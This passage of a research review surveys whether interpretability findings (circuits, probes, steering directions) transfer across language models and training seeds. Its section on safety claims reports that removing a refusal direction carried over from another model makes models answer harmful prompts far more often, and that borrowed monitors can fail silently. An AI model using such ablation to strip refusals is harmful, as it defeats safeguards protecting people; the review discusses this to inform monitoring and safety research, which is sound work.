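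The table shows how interfering with the cores affected each task. For agreement, the figure is the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural preference than a singular one. For indirect objects, it is the equivalent probability for prompts with different correct names. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preferences are completely reversed.

| Intervention | Subject–verb agreement | Indirect objects |
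|---|---|---|
| Keep only the core or cores | At least 0.91 | Above 0.99 |
| Remove them | At most 0.25 | 0.53 to 0.69 |
| Reverse the activity in them | At most 0.10 | Below 0.07, at either place alone |

With the agreement core removed, the model scored 0.25, which means that its remaining activity favoured the wrong verb. If the removal had only erased information, the score would have been near 0.5. The remaining activity therefore still carried some information about number, but it pushed in the opposite direction.

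For indirect objects, Schiffman fitted a linear map $A$ from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last token:

$$\Delta z_{\text{last}} \approx A\,\Delta z_{\text{name}}$$

Each $\Delta z$ is the difference between a core's activity and its average. Schiffman fitted the map to activity recorded without interventions. He then replaced the activity in the core at the repeated name with activity from a prompt in which the names had swapped roles, and checked how well the map predicted the change at the last token. On average, each model's own map predicted 77% of that change.

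Schiffman then used one model's map in another, translating between the two models' coordinates by aligning their ordinary activity. The transferred maps predicted 60% of the change on average, nearly four fifths as much as a model's own map. With a shuffled alignment, they predicted 0%.

This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than the direction for singular and plural, because it concerns a relation between two intermediate states, and the interventions show that both states affect the answer. However, a linear map describes only the overall relation, so two models could produce the same one with different sets of attention heads or a different number of steps in between.

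Sun and Toneva's comparison, described earlier, found weaker evidence of convergence, since congruity was much lower between GPT-2 and Pythia models than within either family. The studies used different tasks and levels of description, so both results can be right. Models may share a procedure for indirect objects and still solve other tasks differently.

### Similarity before and after the "decision" layers

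Other researchers have compared all of the activity in different models instead of extracting the part that matters for one task. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Simon and colleagues list representations shared across models as one of the regularities that a theory of deep learning could explain.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that the similarity does not extend to reasoning. Their main comparison covered 14 models from eight families and 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA similarity between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after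 it.

The high similarity in the early layers is weak evidence that training made the models agree. Pairs of untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs, so most of the early similarity could come from the models' shared design and from being given the same questions.

The low figure for the later layers, 0.274, is also hard to interpret, because elsewhere Usama and Chang report an average similarity of 0.944 in middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones. The dividing line may not mark a decision either, since a classifier could predict failure just by recognising a difficult question, before the model had reached any answer.

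Even if activity in the later layers does differ greatly, models could still share a mechanism there. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, and these need not be the directions that determine the answer. Suppose that two networks store exactly the same variable with a variance of 1, and each also has unrelated activity with a variance of 9. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 9^2} \approx 0.012$$

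although the networks agree perfectly about the variable. Schiffman's cores for singular and plural, and those at the last token for indirect objects, were in the later layers of all six models. They matched across families despite occupying only a small part of each model's activity.

The study's other results give better reasons to distrust overall similarity. Models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), so a high similarity score does not require a shared way of reaching correct answers. Usama and Chang also found a signal of correctness that partly transferred between models, although it predicted success only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this signal changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the questions tested, so models can share information that has little effect on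 what they do.

These results don't refute convergence across seeds, because the 14 models differed in design, size and training data, any of which could make their later layers less alike.

### Arithmetic

Mathematical word problems were an exception to Usama and Chang's result about difficulty. On these problems, the models were more alike when most succeeded (0.89) than when most failed (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so successful models have to compute in similar ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test.

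The similarity scores may not show that the models share a mechanism, because they were measured at the last token of the question, before the model had written any working. They may reflect how the models understood the problem rather than how they calculated. Networks can also learn different methods for even simple arithmetic. Those trained on modular addition, for example, can combine the same waves in different ways.

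Researchers would have to trace the intermediate steps of plain sums in several language models to find out whether the models add by one method or by a collection of shortcuts. They could then replace the activity that represents a carried digit, for example, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the models shared an algorithm. Similarity scores for whole word problems can't show which method the models use.

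### Few seeds and small models

Comparing different models answers a different question from comparing seeds of one model. Agreement between models from several families is more impressive than agreement between seeds, because the families differ in design. But each family contributes only one or a few models, so the comparison can't show how often another run of the same model would learn something else. Schiffman's six models come from four families. Even if those families were a random sample, agreement among all four would be compatible with an exception rate of up to 53%.

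Studies of different seeds deliberately use the same training data, because they test whether training finds the same algorithm again under the same conditions. When different model families share an algorithm, however, it may come from language in general or from the particular texts that the models have in common. Large language models are all trained on a lot of public web text, and Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlapping data makes representations more alike.

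The evidence also comes mostly from small or older models. The GPT-2 and Pythia models in the seed comparisons described here all have fewer than a billion parameters, and Schiffman's larger models date from 2024. None of these studies compares copies of a 2026 frontier model trained from different seeds. Training several copies would be extremely expensive, and outside researchers can't inspect the weights of most frontier models.

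Researchers could still learn from a smaller experiment, training several seeds of one medium-sized model and repeating Schiffman's test with maps borrowed from other seeds. If those maps predicted about 77% of the change, as a model's own map does, the drop to 60% between families would probably reflect differences in design or data. If they predicted only about 60%, changing the seed alone would be enough to explain the drop.

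## How far can an interpretability finding be generalised to other models?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most research on circuits covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint. People who use the results usually want to apply them to another network, such as a larger model, a newer version or the same design trained again. Repeating the analysis from scratch takes a lot of work, especially in large models, and how much of it they can skip depends on what the two networks have in common.

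### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two language models to have the same circuit. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of neurons, so it can't show whether two circuits match. Trott proposes five other kinds of correspondence:

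| Kind | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are |
| Positional | Components in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | Components that form at the same point in training |
| Relational | Components that interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | Components that occupy a similar region or form a similar shape in the space of weights or activity |

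Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other descriptions as further evidence. Induction heads fit four of the descriptions: they perform the same function in models of many sizes, form at similar times in training, work with a head that attends to the previous token, and tend to be at similar relative depths. The weight symmetries described earlier make a configurational match harder to establish.

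To test timing and position, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the token before it. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.8. Trott calculated these scores for nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training.

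The highest score in each model tended to rise sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models, although scores in larger models began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. Curves for models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The shared timing of the jump, between about 500 and 2,000 steps in a training run of 143,000, is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, jump once and level off will correlate strongly.

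The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. This is a real difference, unlike the numbering of heads within a layer, because a head in layer 4 can use the output of layer 3 but not the other way round. Trott suggests that there may be several attractors for where these heads form, but did not disturb any of the models to test this. The experiment also measured only where the heads attended, not how they affected the model's predictions.

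*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. Different seeds of the smallest Pythia model developed this ability along similar paths, but the layer with the most important heads varied.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

If two models have corresponding components, it should be possible to translate a circuit from one to the other. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a translator that works as follows:

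1. Score every component of the smaller model by its importance for a task. The components are the attention heads and the MLPs, which are the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer. The Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters has 528 of them, so this gives a list $s$ of 528 numbers.
2. Multiply the list by a table of weights $W$ to predict the importance of the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter model: $\hat{s} = sW$.
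3. Convert each prediction into a number $m$ between 0 and 1.
4. Run the larger model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, and set each component's activity to a mixture of the two:

$$\tilde{A} = m A_{\text{clean}} + (1-m) A_{\text{corrupt}}$$

5. Adjust $W$ so that the model's output stays close to its normal output, with a penalty on the average $m$ to stop $W$ from simply keeping every component.

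Training $W$ doesn't require finding a circuit in the larger model. Shao and colleagues trained it on five tasks, then used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. They scored each predicted circuit by how much of the full model's performance it preserved, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Random tables scored 0.25. For the two Llama models above, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 across the six tasks, while circuits found directly in the larger model averaged 0.38.

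The translator did better than direct search here partly because direct search did badly. On subtraction, direct search scored 0.25, no better than a random table, while the predicted circuit scored 0.49. The predictions did depend on the smaller model's circuit, since shuffling its importance scores lowered the results. But on one set of science questions, the predictions still scored 0.40 with shuffling, compared with 0.47 without it, so some of the translator's success on that task must come from having learned which components of the larger model are generally important.

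For multiple-choice questions, Shao and colleagues also report results for other pairs of models. They divide the predicted circuit's score by the direct circuit's score, which gives 28% to 33% for the Qwen models. A random table would get 22% to 25% by this measure, so the last column below subtracts the random score before dividing.

| Smaller and larger model | Random table | Predicted circuit | Direct search | Share of the improvement recovered |
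|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer gets harder as the gap between models grows. For the Llama models, though, the predicted circuits scored about the same in the 3B and 8B models, and only the direct search improved. On this task, the method predicts a larger Llama model's circuit better than random guessing would, but it is almost no help with Qwen.

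### One task can involve several mechanisms

The translator starts from one list of scores for each task, which makes sense only if a model handles all examples of the task in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption within single models, using 32 variants of four tasks. The variants kept the rule of each task but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter. For example, prompts for indirect objects could mention three people instead of two.

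The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model performed poorly on. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
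|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of the failures in entity binding were large. In Qwen, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list preserved 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. By contrast, every circuit for completing a repeated sequence, which is what induction heads do, worked on the other variants of that task.

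A model may use related methods for two tasks even when a circuit transfers in only one direction. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three, possibly because the simpler circuit is part of the larger one. The noise estimate came from resampling the test prompts, not from repeating the search for circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues' Pythia results show that a search can find different circuits that do the same job, so some of the failed transfers may come from the search.

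A circuit that performs well can still combine several mechanisms, and its score may not reveal this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. That circuit preserved 92% of Llama's performance on addition and 70% on entity binding, about as much as circuits found separately for each task. Yet each of the separate circuits failed on the other task.

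The choice of prompts limits what a circuit finding can show about other models. Suppose one team finds a circuit in model A using prompts with two people, and another team finds a different circuit in model B using prompts with three. The models could still work in the same way, because the prompts alone could explain the difference. If both teams use two-person prompts and find matching circuits, they have shown that the models work alike on those prompts, but not on the task in general.

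Rai and colleagues recommend defining a circuit by the examples that depend on it instead of by the name of a task. They tried to find these groups of examples automatically by clustering prompts according to which connections mattered for each. The method mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, it did not consistently do better than dividing the prompts at random.

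### What a shared algorithm tells you about the next model

If many runs have learned the same algorithm, a researcher knows what to look for in the next one. In a new network trained on modular addition, they can look for waves at a few frequencies, but they still have to measure which frequencies it uses. In a new language model, they can look for attention heads that detect a repeated name and heads that copy the other name, and predict that interfering with the first group will change what the second group copies. They can't assume that either group is in the same layer as before.

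Directions are also hard to reuse without adjustment. Schiffman's three Markov-chain networks represented the same four symbols in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a direction copied from one network should have little effect on another's answers. Lists of components transfer least well. Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts across seeds for only 1% to 4% of neurons. Biderman and colleagues argue that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description because it records a detail of one run.

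The researcher also has to consider every algorithm that training is known to produce. A model that tracks rearrangements of objects may have learned either the parity method or the associative method, and someone who tests for only one could misread a model that learned the other. If the timing is also similar across runs, the researcher knows which checkpoints to examine, such as those around step 1,000 for previous-token heads in a Pythia model.

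Trott considers the objection that researchers won't need to generalise findings between models, because automated tools will soon let them analyse each new model from scratch. The objection is largely right for someone who cares about only one finished model. But analysing each model from scratch doesn't help with predictions about a model that nobody has trained yet, and even with perfect tools, researchers would still need a way to describe how models differ.

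### Reusing probes and steering directions

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activity. A steering direction is a vector that changes the network's behaviour when added to its activity. If two networks arrange the same information differently, a fitted map between their activities may still allow probes and steering directions from one to be used on the other.

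Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 110 pairs formed from 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave both models in a pair the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. They then carried over a direction that makes models refuse requests, a direction that identifies correct answers and a probe for sentiment. Success was the share of the target model's own effect that the borrowed tool reproduced:

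$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the result with no tool. If the target model's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 80% and a direction from another model raises them to 60%, $R$ is 75%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers (TruthfulQA) | Correct answers (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
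| Ordinary questions in nine subjects | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| The same questions plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 98% | 88% |

TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions and ARC tests school science. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to produce the improvement in the last row. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect.

The map can transfer a direction only if its training prompts vary along that direction. It is fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. For a single independent direction with total squared variation $v$ and penalty $\lambda$, the map keeps a fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the direction, which is 90% when $v$ is nine times $\lambda$ and nothing when $v$ is zero. This explains the poor results on ARC. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without the candidate answers that the direction is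 used to judge.

Borrowing a tool from another model doesn't always save work. The target's own refusal direction, built from the same 32 prompts, was almost as good as the borrowed one. Borrowing saved more work for correctness and sentiment, where the borrowed tools did better than any the researchers could build in the target without labels. The averages exclude targets whose own tool barely worked, so they do not show that every model has the mechanism.

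Reading a property and changing it are also different tests. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared both in three models from different families. Probes borrowed from another model kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the target model's own probe had, while borrowed steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria. The maps between the models were built from neutral text, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that adding relevant prompts would have reduced the loss.

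Even within one model, a good probe can be a poor steering direction. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with a simpler direction, the difference between the average activity for true and false answers. Anyone who reuses a probe to control a model should therefore test separately how well it steers.

Sometimes features carry over to another model but a classifier built on them does not. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes moving such classifiers, called probes, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those involving code or language identification. Retraining the probes on the same features fixed the problem on both kinds of dataset.

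### Studying small models in place of large ones

Whether a small model is a good substitute depends on what the researcher wants to learn from it. Armstrong and colleagues found that a refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well in the 70-billion-parameter model as the larger model's own refusal direction. Shao and colleagues' lists of components transferred much less well, even between models much closer in size. A small model can therefore be useful for developing a probe or forming a hypothesis about an algorithm, but not for finding out which attention heads matter in a larger model.

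Small models can also be a poor guide to when, and how often, larger models learn a mechanism. Trott's larger models formed previous-token heads earlier, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the share of seeds that learned to add long numbers rose with model size. A small model's failure to learn a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a large one will fail too. Shao and colleagues found that circuits often transferred more easily from larger models to smaller ones than the other way round, but this direction is less useful because larger models take more work to analyse.

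### Safety claims based on one training run

Suppose a developer examines a finished model and finds the direction that controls whether it refuses dangerous requests. To support a claim about that model, the developer needs tests on varied prompts but no evidence from other seeds. If the developer claims instead that the training procedure reliably produces this mechanism, the evidence is a single run. By the formula for matching runs given earlier, that is compatible with up to 95% of runs lacking the mechanism.

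Ordinary performance tests may not reveal the exceptions. Li and colleagues studied two kinds of model that both learned to track rearrangements but differed in how well they handled longer sequences. A developer who retrained a model and tested it only on familiar inputs could miss such a change, so developers have to repeat internal safety checks on the new weights.

A monitor borrowed from another model could also fail without any obvious sign. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, the refusal direction lost nearly all its effect when the map between models was trained only on mathematics problems. They propose a coverage score that measures how much of a direction the map's training data covers, and it can be calculated without labels. Refusal directions recovered 99% of their effect on average when this score was at least 0.95, and 4% when it was below 0.8. However, when the training data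 was held fixed, the score did not predict which pairs of models would work best together.

Transfer can also help attackers. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a refusal direction that had been found in a different model, an automated checker flagged 33% to 54% of the models' responses to harmful prompts as unsafe, compared with 6% to 8% without the removal. This adds little to the existing danger, because the attacker needs access to the target model's internal activity, and anyone with that access could find the direction there.

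### Look for what stays the same, or study what varies?

Schiffman responds to this variation by studying only what independently trained networks share. The idea comes partly from control theory, where many different systems can respond to inputs in the same way. For linear systems, engineers can remove every internal variable that the input can't affect or that has no effect on the output. This leaves a smallest version of the system, which is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. Algorithmic cores are an attempt to find something similar in transformers, although transformers are not linear and the guarantee of uniqueness doesn't apply to them.

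Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study the variation itself, by following training and changing the seed, data and other conditions. They note that researchers who average over seeds assume, often implicitly, that the differences are noise. A network's training history can also explain a feature that looks important in the finished model. For example, later research found that neurons responding to only one class of image, which once seemed a promising way to understand networks, harmed performance and were left over from early training.

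They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict what a training run will produce, redirect a run in progress, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. They accept that developers often need quick fixes for safety problems in the meantime. Most developers release only one finished model, which is a practical obstacle to this work, but Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as suites that researchers can use instead.

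Finding out what stays the same requires examining a range of runs, so Schiffman's approach depends on the kind of data Biderman and colleagues want to collect. The approaches differ most in how they treat exceptions. A mechanism found in 95 of 100 runs may be enough to explain how networks usually add, but the other five runs may matter more for a safety case.

### What a paper should report

A paper that generalises from its results should state which models the generalisation covers and how those models are expected to be alike. Evidence that Pythia models develop previous-token heads after about 2 billion tokens, for example, does little to show which layer the heads will be in. The paper should also report the number of training runs, including failed ones, and count exceptions separately for each property. Even if all nine Pythia seeds of one size agree, the true exception rate could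 be as high as 28%.

Researchers need to test a finding across prompts as well as models. Following Rai and colleagues, they can test a circuit on variants of the task that they did not use to find it, and report each result instead of only the average. Comparisons across models also need the baseline described earlier, which comes from repeating the method on one model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that often fewer than half of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when it is retrained with a different seed. It recommends publishing the proportion that reappear alongside the reconstruction error.

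Control results can vary just as much. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a control experiment that removed randomly chosen attention heads from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. With the original random choice, the model scored 36% on a copying test, against a baseline of 4%. Eight further random choices gave an average of 8% and a maximum of 28%, so the original result was an outlier. The paper recommends at least five random choices whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

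When researchers transfer a tool from one model to another, readers need to know which data they used to fit the map between the models, how well the target model's own tool works, and how well a random one does. The Qwen results above would look about two to five times better if the random tool's score were not subtracted. Before studying the next model, researchers can also write down which intermediate quantities they expect to find and which interventions should change the answer, so that they learn where the finding stops applying if the prediction fails.
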